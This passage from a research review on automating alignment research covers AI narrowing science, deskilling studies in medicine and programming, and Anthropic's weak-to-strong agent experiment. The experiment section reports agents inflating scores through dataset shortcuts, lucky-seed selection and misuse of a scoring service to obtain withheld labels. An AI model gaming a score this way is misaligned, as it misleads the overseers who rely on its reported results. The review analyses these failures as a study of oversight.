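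The best causal evidence suggests that AI broadens what science studies. AlphaFold is an AI model that predicts the shapes of proteins, which researchers otherwise have to work out by slow experiments. In July 2021, biologists gained access to hundreds of thousands of its predictions almost overnight. Hill and Stein (2026), in *How Artificial Intelligence Shapes Science*, found that basic research on proteins whose shapes were previously unknown then rose by 15 to 40% relative to research on proteins whose shapes were already known. They found no such shift in early drug development.

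AlphaFold supplied data on neglected proteins and biologists moved towards them, which still fits the idea that researchers go where the data are. Whether AI narrows a field may therefore depend on whether people use it to analyse existing data or to fill gaps. It may also depend on how capable the AI is. *Bridging Distant Ideas* (2026) summarises two theoretical models by the economist Joshua Gans, in which modestly capable AI makes incremental work more attractive and only highly capable AI leads scientists towards novel research.

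### How varied are ideas from language models?

Experiments in which language models propose the research come closer to agenda choice. In early ones, reviewers rated each idea individually. In 2024, Si and colleagues reported that experts judged a model's research ideas to be more novel than those of human experts. In the follow-up, *The Ideation–Execution Gap* (2025), 43 researchers carried out randomly assigned ideas from both sources. Once reviewers saw the results, their scores fell more for the model's ideas than for the human ideas, and the human ideas scored higher on many measures.

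Such ratings can't reveal whether a model keeps having the same kind of idea. Tang and Yang (2026), in *AI Research Agents Narrow Scientific Exploration*, tested this with 219,655 ideas in 155 research areas. They gave AI agents five related papers at a time and asked for something novel. Most of the agents could also search for more papers. The team then measured distances on a map like the one in the Nature study:

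| Measure | AI ideas | Human papers |
|---|---|---|
| Average distance between ideas in the same area | 0.554 | 0.599 |
| Average distance from the five starting papers | 0.322 | 0.410 |
| Share of the next year's most common keywords covered | 28.5% | 36.5% |

The first row amounts to 7.5% less variety. The second comparison is somewhat unfair to the agents, because a human paper counted if it cited any one of the five starting papers, even in passing. Four of the five language models were also fairly small, but GPT-5.4, the strongest of the five, had the largest gap in variety. Combining ideas from different models did little to close the gap.

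The agents mostly kept the questions they were given and changed the methods. Only 10.5% of their ideas contained a research question absent from the starting papers, while 90.4% contained a new method.

*Measuring the Gap Between Human and LLM Research Ideas* (Chen, Zhao and Cohan, 2026) reconstructed the earlier work behind each of 11,683 published papers and asked nine models for an idea based on that same work. Between 47.1% and 64.2% of the models' ideas set out to connect separate lines of research, compared with 12.1% of the human ones. Human researchers more often tried to explain something, measure it or find out where it fails. The prompt may have widened this difference by directing the models to look for gaps *across* the papers.

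Newer models may produce more varied ideas. Bao and colleagues had 26 models propose hypotheses for puzzles taken from recent preprints. Reasoning models covered a wider range than models without built-in reasoning, which clustered together. *AI and Its Impact on Creativity and Diversity* (Ulrich, 2026) found that newer models gave more varied ideas for student products, and that pooling models from different companies or varying the prompts brought variety almost to the human level. Pooling may have helped more in that study because inventing a product that costs less than $50 is a much looser task than extending five scientific papers.

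Every model in Bao's study was less likely than people to propose that something has no effect. Published papers contain few examples to learn from, because scientists often leave such results unpublished.

### What would carry over to an AI that sets the agenda

A preference for questions that are easy to measure is the effect most likely to carry over to AI systems that choose research agendas. Scientists in the Nature study could still choose topics with little data, and many did, out of curiosity or because they thought the topic mattered. An agent that ranks research directions by expected gains on a benchmark would have neither reason to work on alignment failures that still lack one. This is an inference, but it assumes only that the agent has a score to pursue and pursues it.

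The idea experiments suggest two further problems. An agent allowed to choose its own questions may mostly repeat the ones it was given, with new methods attached, much as the AARs in a later case converged on familiar techniques. It may also be slow to ask whether a safety method fails, although finding that out is one of the most useful things alignment research can do.

Human review would not necessarily correct this narrowing. The 6,749 scientists who rated ideas for Bao and colleagues preferred ideas that resembled their own work, and gave more weight to whether an idea was probably true than to whether it was new. AI reviewers were no substitute, since their ratings never had a correlation above 0.35 with the scientists' ratings.

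AlphaFold suggests that making neglected questions easier to study would be a more practical remedy. Zhicheng Lin, a psychologist at Yonsei University, made a similar proposal to Zhao: build better datasets in fields that have made little use of AI. In alignment research, this would mean building tests for failures that have none, so that agents could work on those failures. Someone would still have to decide which failures to test for, and that decision would shape what the agents study.

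## What automation does to human skill

Outside chemists found the A-Lab's errors because they could read X-ray scans better than its software. If automation weakens skills like that, fewer people will be able to catch similar mistakes or judge whether an AI agent has picked a sensible line of research.

Direct measurements of deskilling in autonomous laboratories are scarce. Studies of laboratory work mostly describe how jobs have changed, not how well staff could still do them unaided. The best measurements come from medicine and programming, and applying them to researchers requires inference.

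### Doctors who worked with AI and then without it

During a colonoscopy, a doctor uses a camera to search the large bowel for adenomas, growths that can turn into cancer. The usual measure of a doctor's performance is the share of examinations that find at least one adenoma. AI software can help by marking suspicious spots on the screen.

Budzyń, Romańczyk and colleagues (2025), in *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy*, studied four Polish clinics that introduced such software in late 2021. From then on, the software turned on or off automatically depending on the date, as part of a separate randomised trial. The team compared examinations done without AI in roughly the three months before the software arrived with those done without AI in the three months after. They excluded the first 100 examinations at each clinic after the change, to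 give the doctors time to get used to the software. Each of the 19 doctors had done more than 2,000 colonoscopies.

| | Examinations | Found at least one adenoma |
|---|---|---|
| Before the software arrived | 795 | 28.4% |
| Afterwards, software off | 648 | 22.4% |
| Afterwards, software on | 734 | 25.3% |

The detection rate without AI fell by 6 percentage points (95% confidence interval 1.6 to 10.5). Budzyń and colleagues suspect that the doctors came to rely on the software and were less motivated and focused without it. If so, the fall would reflect a change of habit as much as a loss of ability, and three months is a short time for doctors with decades of experience to forget how to spot a growth.

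The last row of the table is puzzling because the Polish doctors found fewer adenomas with AI than they had before it arrived, although that difference was not statistically significant after adjustment for other factors. An earlier randomised trial of the same software had found that it raised detection by about a fifth, which would have taken these doctors from 28.4% to about 34%. Budzyń and colleagues suggest that randomised trials may exaggerate the benefit of AI, because the doctors in the comparison group have also been using it on other days. But a change in the patients or the workload would also lower detection rates both with and without AI.

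The clinics did 1,382 examinations in the second period, up from 795 in the first. Poland had suspended its colonoscopy screening programme on 1 January 2022, in the middle of the study, which freed up appointments for people on the waiting list. Busier doctors may have looked less carefully, and the team had no data on how long they spent looking. Patients in the second period were also slightly younger, which would lower the detection rate, and more of them were men, which would raise it. The decline in detection remained after the team adjusted for age and sex. It was largest at the two clinics that had started with the highest rates, and some of that may be because their starting rates were high by chance.

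In one of several replies the journal published, *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy*, van de Sande, Sleijfer and colleagues (2025) prefer the term "skill reallocation". When a tool reliably does part of a job, doctors practise that part less and pay more attention to others, such as making sure they have seen the whole bowel wall. In their view, this is unsafe only if hospitals fail to preserve the skills doctors need when the AI is absent or wrong. They recommend tracking performance with and without AI separately and scheduling regular practice with the AI off.

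Two gastroenterologists in Israel, Asaf Levartovsky and Uri Kopylov, were more worried about trainees, who might learn to look for the software's markings rather than for growths. Budzyń and two co-authors replied to van de Sande and colleagues and the other correspondents that they had designed the study to generate hypotheses, not to settle the question.

A Norwegian trial has since found no lasting loss of skill. Pedersen, Mori and colleagues (2026), in *Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy among endoscopists*, followed 13 doctors through 5,013 examinations before they had AI, while they used it, and after the team took it away. The researchers measured the share of examinations that found a growth of at least 5 millimetres.

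| | Before AI | With AI | After AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Six experienced doctors | 28.3% | 26.7% | 27.2% |
| Seven less experienced doctors | 31.9% | 39.5% | 36.3% |

The less experienced doctors did better while they had the software. After adjusting for differences between patients, the team found no significant difference between either group's first and final rates. Pedersen and colleagues point out that researchers measured the Polish doctors' unaided work during a period when those doctors still used AI on other days, whereas the Norwegian doctors had stopped using it. Any loss of skill may therefore be temporary. That would be less reassuring for a laboratory that never switches its software off than for a hospital that can do so for a while.

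The Norwegian result has weaknesses too. Three of the less experienced doctors did 25 or fewer examinations in the last phase. The group had also gained well over a year of experience by then, which could have hidden a loss of skill. A third study lasted three years and has the same problem, though an editorial about it, *Long-term learning and not deskilling*, calls it reassuring. *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review from October 2026, found only one study with direct evidence of deskilling among clinicians, the Polish one.

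### Programmers who learned with or without AI

Unlike experienced doctors, who already had a skill to lose, a new researcher who starts out with AI may never acquire one. Shen and Tamkin tested this in *How AI Impacts Skill Formation* (2026) with 52 programmers who had to learn Trio, a library of ready-made code for running several operations at once. The programmers had up to 35 minutes to complete two tasks, and a randomly chosen half could use an AI assistant that could write the full solution. Everyone then took a quiz without AI.

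The AI group scored 4.15 points lower on the 27-point quiz. The paper reports this gap as 17%, although 4.15 of 27 points is closer to 15%. The AI group was not significantly faster either, because some members spent a long time writing questions to the assistant.

The gap was widest on questions about finding and explaining errors in code, the skill people most need to check an AI's work. Shen and Tamkin think this is because people without AI had more practice. They typically ran into three errors during the tasks and had to fix them, while the typical AI user ran into one.

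Shen and Tamkin also watched recordings of the AI users' screens and identified six ways of working:

| How people used the AI | People | Average time | Average quiz score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Had it write code, then asked questions to understand the code | 2 | 24 min | 86% |
| Asked for code and explanations together | 3 | 24 min | 68% |
| Asked only about concepts and fixed errors themselves | 7 | 22 min | 65% |
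| Had it write all the code | 4 | 19.5 min | 39% |
| Started with questions, then handed over the coding | 4 | 22 min | 35% |
| Repeatedly had it fix or check their code | 4 | 31 min | 24% |

The first and fourth rows are the most interesting comparison, because people in both groups had the AI write their code, but one group also asked a few follow-up questions. Some AI users said afterwards that they had been lazy and still had gaps in their understanding.

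However, the groups are tiny, and people chose how to use the AI. Those who asked about concepts may have been keener to learn, so telling everyone to ask such questions might help less than the table suggests. The experiment also lasted about an hour and tested one library, Trio, which the participants didn't need for their jobs. Shen and Tamkin expect AI agents to impair learning more than their chat assistant did, since users do even less with agents, but they did not test this.

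Other randomised trials have found average effects in opposite directions. *Toward Measuring AI's Effects on Skill Formation* (2026) describes a trial by Contractor and Reyes in which access to an AI assistant raised people's scores by 0.27 standard deviations when they later worked without it. This modest gain mostly lasted for at least a week. In another set of trials, with 1,222 participants in total, AI help made people worse at working unaided afterwards.

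The trials agree more on who learns. In the study by Contractor and Reyes, the gains went mostly to people who asked for explanations, and people who had the assistant write text for them lost their gains once it was taken away. In the larger set, the harm fell mostly on people who asked for solutions rather than hints. This fits what Shen and Tamkin saw, but the trials randomly assigned access to AI, not how people used it.

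### What changes in the laboratory

One widely cited paper about AI in a materials laboratory should be disregarded as evidence that AI helps scientists, harms them or changes what they do. Toner-Rodgers, then a doctoral student in economics at MIT, posted *Artificial Intelligence, Scientific Discovery, and Product Innovation* online in November 2024. MIT stated in *Assuring an accurate research record* (2025) that it had "no confidence in the provenance, reliability or validity of the data" and asked for the paper to be withdrawn. Daron Acemoglu and David Autor, two MIT economists thanked in the paper, warned that nobody should rely on its findings.

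More reliable evidence comes from bioscience laboratories. In *The digitalisation paradox of everyday scientific labour*, Ribeiro, Meckin and colleagues (2023) used observation, interviews and surveys to study how automation had changed the work of synthetic biologists, who redesign organisms to give them new abilities. They found that much routine work persisted and that some of it was new, although supporters of automation often expect it to free scientists from such work. *How are everyday scientific practices influenced by automation and digitalization?*, a summary from the team's own university, the University of Manchester, reports that scientists spent time checking and standardising data and preparing, repairing and supervising robots. Ribeiro wrote in *AI could make more work for us, instead of simplifying our lives* (2023) that the robots also led to extra hypotheses, which then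 needed more experiments.

Automation changed what these scientists practised, but the study did not measure whether they became worse at anything. The extra hypotheses may even have given them more experience of deciding what was worth testing.

The duties of the A-Lab's graduate students have changed in a similar way. Students who log in at night to restart stalled runs are learning to diagnose a jammed rack through a camera. This is a real skill, but catching the laboratory's misread scans would have required a different one. Scientific American reports that the team has also had to improvise, once attaching a fake finger to a machine so that the robots could start it.

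Gerbrand Ceder, who runs the A-Lab, has noticed the opposite effect. He told Scientific American that people who wait three months for an answer lose interest in the question, while those who get answers quickly stay engaged and ask different questions. If people still choose the questions, as they do at the A-Lab, fast experiments could let them practise choosing far more often. A student who sees the results of fifty ideas in a year may develop better judgement than one who sees four. But Ceder's account is the impression of someone who built such a laboratory, and people can be engaged with research without being good at it.

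Researchers seem wary of automating interpretation. In *Researchers' perceptions of automating scientific research*, Douglas (2025) interviewed 18 people at a national science agency, who wanted practical benefits from automation but were hesitant to automate data analysis. Because the interviews cover only researchers' views, they don't show how automation has affected their skills.

### Why the person on standby loses the skill

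Bainbridge's *Ironies of Automation* (1983), which is mainly about industrial plants and aircraft, explains how automation can undermine the people meant to supervise it. Designers automate whatever they can and leave the rest to a human operator, who must watch for faults and take over when something goes wrong.

Operators need practice to take over from an automated system, but the system now does most of the work they would have practiced on. Physical skills fade without use, and knowledge becomes harder to recall. Knowledge also develops properly only when people act on it and see what happens, so classroom training is a poor substitute. Yet operators need more skill than normal when a fault occurs, because the process is behaving unusually. Bainbridge noted that the people supervising automated plants at the time had once run them by hand, and that later generations could not be expected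 to have the same skills.

Watching is difficult too, because even a motivated person cannot effectively watch a display where little happens for more than about half an hour. An alarm can replace the watcher, but then someone has to notice if the alarm fails. Making operators keep a written log does not solve this, because people can copy down numbers without taking them in. In some autonomous laboratories, people no longer write the notes. *Scientists are teaching AI-powered robots to run lab experiments* (Riddle, 2026) quotes Reshma Shetty, a co-founder of Ginkgo Bioworks, on the "really wild moment" when she first saw a notebook entry that a model had written.

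Bainbridge's point about decisions is the part of her argument most relevant to agenda choice. A computer may weigh more factors than a person can, and faster, so an operator cannot check every step and can only judge whether the overall decision seems acceptable. But if the owners installed the computer because human judgement was not good enough, the operator has no sound basis for overruling it. Bainbridge called monitoring such a computer an impossible task.

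Automatic control can also hide a developing fault by compensating for it until the problem is too large to control. Bainbridge therefore wanted automated systems to fail obviously. She also suggested letting operators run the process by hand for a short time in every shift, training them on simulators, and having the computer work by methods and at a speed that people can follow, even if that is less efficient. Operators of the most reliable systems may need the most training, because they get the fewest chances to practise.

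The A-Lab fits this pattern well. Students get regular practice at fixing rack jams because the robots stop when one happens, but nobody got practice at catching misread scans, since the software kept running after it made those errors.

### Does the argument apply to judging research directions?

Suppose an AI agent chooses which alignment problems to work on, and a senior researcher reviews its choices once a month. At first, the researcher has years of experience to draw on. After five years of approving the agent's plans, that experience is out of date, and younger colleagues never had it. Bainbridge's argument predicts that the reviews will become a formality. Several steps in that prediction have little or no evidence behind them:

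| Step | Nearest evidence | What nobody has tested |
|---|---|---|
| Researchers learn to judge directions by choosing some and seeing the results | Bainbridge's account of plant operators | Whether people learn much when results take years |
| Experienced researchers get worse at it if an agent does the choosing | The Polish decline in detection, which the Norwegian trial did not find after AI was gone | Whether research judgement fades as visual searching might |
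| New researchers never become good at it | Shen and Tamkin's programmers | Whether an effect seen after an hour lasts for a career |
| Reviewers with weaker judgement approve worse directions | None of these studies | The whole step |

The first step may be the weakest. A doctor who removes a growth gets a laboratory report on it, and a programmer sees an error message within seconds, but a researcher may wait years to find out whether a research direction was worthwhile and never learn what the alternatives would have produced. If people have always been poor at choosing directions, as Bowkis and colleagues suspect, they have less skill to lose to automation.

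Keeping scientists as reviewers would not make the handover safer. They would be in the position of Bainbridge's operator, who has to step in when automation fails but has lost the skill through lack of practice. They may also get no warning, because an agent's scores can keep rising while it pursues a poor research direction. Reading more of the agent's records is not an easy fix, since reviewers in one case missed misconduct in long logs. Teams that use AI have fewer junior scientists, and if AI is the cause, there may also be fewer people to train as reviewers.

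Alignment teams could adapt the AI-off practice that van de Sande and colleagues recommend for doctors. Researchers would rank the candidate directions themselves before seeing an agent's plan, and the team would pursue a few of their choices alongside the agent's. This would keep people in practice and begin to supply the missing measurements, since the team could compare both sets of choices as results came in. The main drawback is that each person makes only a few such choices a year, so detecting even a large decline in skill could take many researchers and several years.

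## Anthropic's agents choosing ideas for weak-to-strong training

In April 2026, Anthropic published *Automated Weak-to-Strong Researcher*, an experiment on an alignment problem where feedback takes hours instead of years because software can score every attempt. Wen, Qiu and colleagues had nine AI agents propose ideas for solving the problem, test them and share their findings. The agents scored far higher than two of the researchers had. But when nobody assigned them directions, they converged on a few similar methods, and some agents raised their scores in ways that did not help solve the underlying problem.

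### A weak teacher and a strong student

Companies train AI models to behave well largely by having people rate the models' answers, which works only if people can tell good answers from bad ones. People may not be able to judge a million lines of intricate code from a model more capable than they are. *Weak-to-Strong Generalization* (Burns, Izmailov and colleagues, 2023) proposed studying this problem by having a small AI model label examples in place of the human supervisor, then training a larger model on those labels. Researchers call this weak-to-strong training.

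The larger model, or student, can end up more accurate than its teacher. It has already learned a great deal from ordinary text, so the teacher's labels mainly have to show it what the task is. If the student learns the general pattern in those labels without copying the teacher's individual mistakes, it will be right more often than the teacher.

Measuring the improvement takes three test scores:

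1. **Weak.** Researchers train the small model on correct labels and test it.
2. **Student.** The small model labels new examples, making some mistakes. Researchers train the large model on these labels and test it.
3. **Ceiling.** Researchers train another copy of the large model on correct labels and test it.

The *performance gap recovered*, or PGR, is then

PGR = (student − weak) / (ceiling − weak)

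Suppose the teacher gets 60% of the test questions right and the ceiling is 80%. A student that gets 64.6% right has recovered 4.6 of the 20 points, for a PGR of 0.23. A student that gets 79.4% right has recovered 19.4 points, for a PGR of 0.97. The research group EleutherAI points out that a student that copies its teacher perfectly, mistakes included, scores 0. The PGR is negative if the student does worse than its teacher.

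Measuring the ceiling requires correct labels, which nobody would have for a task beyond human ability. Researchers can therefore measure PGR only on tasks that people can already check, and have to hope that the methods also work on tasks that people can't check.

When Burns and colleagues trained GPT-4 on labels from a model at the level of the much older GPT-2, it typically recovered about half of the performance gap between the two models on language tasks. Training GPT-4 to rely more on its own confident predictions raised that to nearly 80%. Results were much poorer for predicting which chatbot answers people prefer, the kind of task Anthropic's agents worked on.

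### What people fixed and what the agents chose

| Decision | Who made it |
|---|---|
| The problem and the score | People |
| The two models and the three datasets | People |
| Each agent's starting direction | People in the main run, agents in a comparison run |
| Specific ideas, experiments and analysis | Agents |

The teacher was an openly available model with about half a billion parameters, the adjustable numbers inside a model, and the student was another with about four billion. The team chose them partly because they are small enough to train in under two hours, so an agent could try many ideas. In one dataset, the task is to predict which of two chat answers people preferred. In the other two, it is to judge whether a solution to a maths or programming problem is correct. The agents developed their ideas on the chat dataset, and the team kept the maths and coding datasets to check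 those ideas later.

All nine agents ran on Claude Opus 4.6. Each had its own workspace, copies of existing methods and access to a forum where the agents posted results. They could also exchange code. A separate service held the correct labels and returned a PGR score whenever an agent submitted predictions.

In the main run, people gave each agent a different and deliberately vague direction, such as using interpretability tools, which examine what happens inside a model, or giving some training examples more weight than others. The agents then came up with the methods. This put them at the second of the four levels of choice, with part of the third. In the comparison run, they also chose their own directions, which put them fully on the third level, but only within a problem that people had defined narrowly.

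### The result

Two of the researchers had spent seven days tuning four published methods, and their best PGR was 0.23. The agents reached 0.97 within five days. They ran for 800 hours in total, which cost about $18,000, or $22 per agent-hour.

The gap is large, but the researchers were adjusting existing methods, while the agents could start from those methods and were free to invent new ones. Even if both researchers had worked ten hours every day, they would have spent 140 hours on the problem, less than a fifth of the agents' total. The result is good evidence that agents can search for methods cheaply, but weaker evidence about how they compare with researchers trying to invent new methods.

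The 0.97 figure is probably also somewhat too high. The correct labels stayed outside the agents' workspaces, but the agents could submit predictions as often as they liked and saw the score each time. Wen and colleagues acknowledge that this made the test set a validation set (data used to choose between methods) rather than a strictly held-out test. Burns and colleagues had also checked their methods against the correct answers many times, but kept their largest model and about half of the language tasks out of that process.

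### The ideas the agents found

Wen and colleagues describe five of the agents' ideas in detail. All five decide which of the teacher's labels deserve more trust.

| How the idea works | PGR on chat |
|---|---|
| Look inside the student for a signal that separates true from false, favour examples where it agrees with the teacher, then adjust the student until its choice no longer depends on the order of the two answers | 0.93 |
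| Estimate how often the teacher is wrong on each kind of example, and correct its labels using the student's own leaning | 0.78 |
| Keep the half of the examples whose labels best fit the way the student already groups similar examples | 0.75 |
| Train first on the half of the labels the teacher is surest of, then more gently on all of them | 0.68 |
| Trust the labels the student learns from readily and soften the ones it doesn't | 0.62 |

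The researchers had expected several of the successful directions to fail. They found most of the ideas simple and intuitive but a few alien, including the third in the table. Understanding and checking an idea took them far less time than coming up with one would have.

The researchers had also worried that agents would keep adding tricks to raise the score, which would make the methods hard to use elsewhere. The methods did become more complex early in the run, but their complexity then levelled off while the PGR kept rising.

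### How the agents narrowed without assigned directions

In the comparison run, another team of nine agents worked without assigned directions. They soon settled on a few methods, mainly self-training, in which a model learns from its own predictions. They improved more slowly than the agents with assigned directions and finished with a lower score. According to Anthropic, their PGR was still almost triple the human result, which would put it a little under 0.7.

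To measure the narrowing, the team had Claude sort every idea into one of eleven families, such as self-training, data filtering or combining several models. It then calculated the Shannon entropy of the agents' current choices, a standard measure of how evenly a group is spread:

H = −Σ p log₂ p

Here p is the share of active agents working in a family, and the sum covers every family in use. The answer is in bits. For nine agents, it works out like this:

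| How nine agents are spread | Entropy |
|---|---|
| One in each of nine families | 3.17 bits |
| Three in each of three families | 1.58 bits |
| Seven in one family, one in each of two others | 0.99 bits |
| All in one family | 0 bits |

In the third row, the family with seven agents contributes 7/9 × 0.363 = 0.28 bits to the entropy, and the two others contribute 1/9 × 3.17 = 0.35 bits each. The total is 0.99 bits, so the group uses three families but is only about as varied as one split evenly between two, which has an entropy of exactly 1 bit.

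Entropy fell quickly in the team without assigned directions and stayed higher in the team with them. Different starting points guarantee only initial variety, but the agents with assigned directions remained spread out even though they could read each other's results and switch to whatever was working. The measure is coarse because two agents in the same family may be testing quite different things, and a different set of families would give different numbers.

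The agents may have converged because they were copies of one model with the same habits, or because they read about each other's successes on the forum and copied them. The team's development work suggests that habit was at least part of the cause. When the researchers had Claude write a large pool of specific ideas before any experiments had started, when there were no successes to copy, the pool was already skewed towards self-training. More rounds of sampling and debate reduced the skew but didn't remove it.

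Similar narrowing appears outside Anthropic's experiment, and *Diversity Collapse in Multi-Agent LLM Systems* (2026) examines it in groups of agents that write research proposals together. Mixing models did little to increase variety in Tang and Yang's study, so replacing some of the nine Claude agents with another company's model might not have helped much.

In development runs, agents did worse when people prescribed a fixed workflow of proposing, planning, coding and testing. Agents without a workflow tended to test an idea's central assumption with a small experiment first, and ran full training only if the assumption held. Agents that had to follow the steps rushed into full training. Agents given the pool of specific ideas also did much worse than agents given the vague directions, partly because many ideas that sounded principled failed in practice and the agents had already committed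 to them. Wen and colleagues did not repeat these development runs at full scale, but together with the main comparison, the results suggest that people should give agents different starting directions and then let them decide how to work.

### Higher scores without better supervision

The team wanted methods for supervising models more capable than their supervisors. PGR is a proxy for that goal, and the agents found several ways to raise it that were unrelated to supervision. The researchers had predicted none of them.

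- **Dataset shortcuts.** In the maths and coding datasets, the agents found patterns that gave away many of the correct labels. They also worked out coding labels in a way that bypassed both the teacher and the student. A person supervising a superhuman model would have no such shortcut.
- **Lucky random seeds.** A random seed is a number that determines chance details of training, such as the order of the examples. Some agents trained the same method with many seeds and kept the best result, a habit related to the resubmitting for luck in a later case.
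- **Misuse of the scoring service.** Some agents used the service to learn correct answers that it was supposed to keep from them.

Picking lucky seeds can noticeably raise a method's score without any change to the method. Suppose its true PGR is 0.60 and chance typically moves a single run up or down by 0.05. The best of 20 runs will average about 0.69, and the best of 100 about 0.73. Luck on this scale couldn't raise a score from 0.23 to 0.97, but it could easily decide which of two good ideas ranks first.

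The team had worked hard to prevent such problems. In the coding dataset, for example, it balanced correct and incorrect solutions at every level of difficulty so that difficulty alone would not reveal the label. Agents still found other patterns, and they found new weaknesses when the team patched the set-up. Limiting submissions helped only when the limit was extreme, at around ten for hundreds of hours of work. With looser limits, the agents rationed their submissions and used the same tricks.

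A common safeguard also failed. Each dataset included test questions that were harder than the training questions or came from a different source, which would normally expose a method that depends on a quirk of the training data. But the shortcuts still worked on the harder maths and coding questions, because those had the same quirks. Wen and colleagues therefore recommend testing the agents' ideas on entirely new datasets.

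Anthropic says it detected and disqualified the entries that used such tricks, so they do not explain the headline result. It had also chosen the chat dataset for the main run because it had proved harder to exploit. But Anthropic did not predict any of the tricks it found, so it cannot be sure it found them all.

Unlike the A-Lab's refinement program, Anthropic's agents could write and run any code they liked, including code that targeted the test itself. This gave them many more ways to raise the score without getting closer to the goal.

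### Whether the ideas worked elsewhere

The team took the two best ideas from the chat dataset and applied them to maths and coding. People could adjust the settings for the new data but not add or remove parts of the method. The best idea worked on both, with a PGR of 0.94 on maths and 0.47 on coding. The coding score was about double the best human-tuned result. The second idea reached 0.75 on maths but lowered performance on coding. It relied heavily on the student model's predictions from before training, which were much weaker for code than for maths.

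These results are the best evidence that the agents found ideas that really work. The ideas came from a different dataset, so shortcuts in the maths and coding datasets can't have shaped them. But the results cover only two ideas and one pair of small models, and only one idea worked on both datasets.

The researchers then tried one of the agents' ideas on a much larger model, Claude Sonnet 4, using the company's production training systems and data on which chat answers people found helpful. The best version raised the result by 0.5 points, which is within measurement noise. Anthropic's summary describes the idea as the agents' most effective one, but Wen and colleagues identify it as the second idea in the table above, which had a PGR of 0.78 on the chat dataset. The trial therefore doesn't show how the method that reached 0.97 would have done.

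The mechanics of that idea help to explain the failure. Suppose the teacher marks answer A as better, and on examples like this one it is right 70% of the time. The student leans towards answer B, with 80% confidence. If their errors are independent, the probability that A is better is

(0.7 × 0.2) / (0.7 × 0.2 + 0.3 × 0.8) ≈ 0.37

so the method changes the label to B. Now suppose the student is only 52% confident in B. The same calculation gives

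(0.7 × 0.48) / (0.7 × 0.48 + 0.3 × 0.52) ≈ 0.68

and the label stays as it was. If the student has hardly any leaning on most examples, the method corrects hardly any labels, and training on them gives much the same result as before.

According to Wen and colleagues, the transfer failed because the large model's preferences on the production data were too weak to correct many labels. They suspect that they measured those preferences badly, because they only had the model pick A or B immediately. Letting it reason first might have produced stronger preferences, but they did not try this. Their explanation is plausible and would be easy to test, but until somebody does, the trial remains a failed transfer.

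They also conclude more generally that the agents' ideas tend to exploit features of the particular models and data used to develop them. The GPT-5 protein project had a milder version of this problem, as its recipes ranked differently in plates than in tubes. Wen and colleagues expect the opposite problem too. Some methods failed on the small student because it was not capable enough, so agents that search on small models may discard ideas that would work on large ones.

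### Is evaluation the new bottleneck?

Wen and colleagues argue that the main constraint on alignment research is moving from proposing and running ideas to designing evaluations. Researchers would need to find scores, models and datasets on which agents can make progress without exploiting flaws in them. They could then hand over well-specified problems to agents and spend their own time on vaguer, riskier ones.

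Much of the experiment supports this. The agents produced ideas faster than people could have, at a cost of $22 an hour, and the most serious problems came from flaws in the tests. Better ideas would not have prevented any of the tricks, but a better score would have prevented several.

The production trial fits the claim less well. The team reports that the evaluation worked there, but that adapting the idea to a new model was difficult and took engineering effort. They stopped after trying one idea and one simple way of measuring preferences. If most of the agents' ideas need this much adaptation, that work could become a bottleneck too. Wen and colleagues partly recognise this when they say that production use involves less clear-cut criteria, such as whether a method fits existing systems and uses hardware efficiently.

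The experiment also started from a problem that Anthropic calls "unusually well-suited to automation", because a single objective score measures success. Most alignment problems have no such score. Designing one requires judging what would count as progress, which is a choice at the fourth level. If people designed the score, they would keep the most consequential decision, but the score would have to withstand hundreds of hours of agents looking for flaws in it.

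PGR shows how difficult this is. Burns and colleagues designed it carefully and still listed two ways it could mislead. Future models may be very good at imitating human mistakes, whereas today's strong models have had little reason to learn to imitate a small model's, so the experiments may avoid the hardest part of the problem. Today's models have also read a lot of text by people who can do the tasks being tested, which may make their ability easier to bring out than superhuman ability would be. For either reason, a method could score 1 on every dataset and still fail with future models.

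Anthropic hopes that better weak-to-strong methods could eventually train agents to judge fuzzier research tasks. That would relieve the bottleneck, but the methods would have to carry over to new kinds of task, and in this experiment they did so only some of the time. Bowkis and colleagues use the experiment as an example of the present arrangement, in which people define a metric and agents optimize it. They see a further danger if agents begin to write the metrics themselves, because a hidden flaw in one would spread to all the later research that used it.

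### Taste or diversity?

Critics of automated research often say that AI models lack *research taste*, a sense of which ideas will turn out well. Wen and colleagues reply that if only results matter, researchers may need diverse ideas more than taste. An elegant idea can do worse than a plain one, and agents that can test hundreds of ideas cheaply may find good ones without taste.

The comparison between the two teams is consistent with this, since the more varied team did better. But people had written its directions, and even a vague suggestion to use interpretability tools or reweight the data conveys a view of what is promising. The varied team therefore had both more diversity and more human taste, and the experiment doesn't show which helped. A third team with directions drawn at random from the research literature would have helped to separate the two.

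Each condition also had only one team. Wen and colleagues' error bands for entropy reflect differences between agents within a team. Agents in a team read the same forum, so one lucky early discovery can affect all nine, and a second pair of teams might have shown a smaller or larger gap.

Other research on the value of diversity is mixed. Audran-Reiss, Armengol-Estapé and colleagues (2025), in *What Does It Take to Be a Good AI Research Agent?*, found that agents with more varied ideas tended to do better on a set of machine-learning competitions. When the researchers deliberately varied the diversity, more of it improved performance, which is stronger evidence than a correlation, though such competitions differ from alignment research. *FML-bench* (2025) compared several agent designs running on the same language model, and those that explored more widely tended to do better. When the design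 stayed the same and the model changed, diversity mattered less than abilities such as reasoning and writing code. In the August 2026 study by Chen and colleagues, which shares authors with the April experiment, how broadly agents explored did not correlate with their scores.

Trying a diverse set of ideas can replace research taste only when each idea is quick to test. Anthropic's agents could train a model in under two hours, so a bad idea wasted little time. If each experiment took two weeks, 800 hours would allow only two, and choosing them well would matter a great deal. The score also has to be reliable, because testing more ideas against a flawed score gives the agents more chances to exploit the flaw.

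Researchers also use taste to choose problems, not just methods. People at Anthropic chose weak-to-strong training over other alignment problems, partly because they thought solving it would help with some of them. The agents never had to make that kind of choice, so their success is little evidence of whether they could.

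## Directions chosen by people and by agents for ten alignment failures

In the April experiment, agents did better when people gave each of them a different direction. Four months later, Chen, Wen and Kirchner tested more directly whether agents need people to choose their directions. In *Automated Researchers Can Reliably Mitigate Alignment Failures*, they ran 30 searches that started from a human researcher's idea and 30 in which the agents chose their own directions, and the two groups did about equally well. This is close to a controlled experiment on the third level of choice, although people still controlled the fourth.

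### How the study scored a method

Each team had five agents running on Claude Opus 4.8 and worked on one alignment failure at a time. The agents were trying to fix small models with roughly two to seven billion parameters. They could use almost any training method, but they could not train on benchmark questions or copy answers from a stronger model.

Three to five benchmarks measured each failure. For each benchmark, the score was the share of the possible improvement that a method achieved:

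gap closed = (score after training − starting score) / (1 − starting score)

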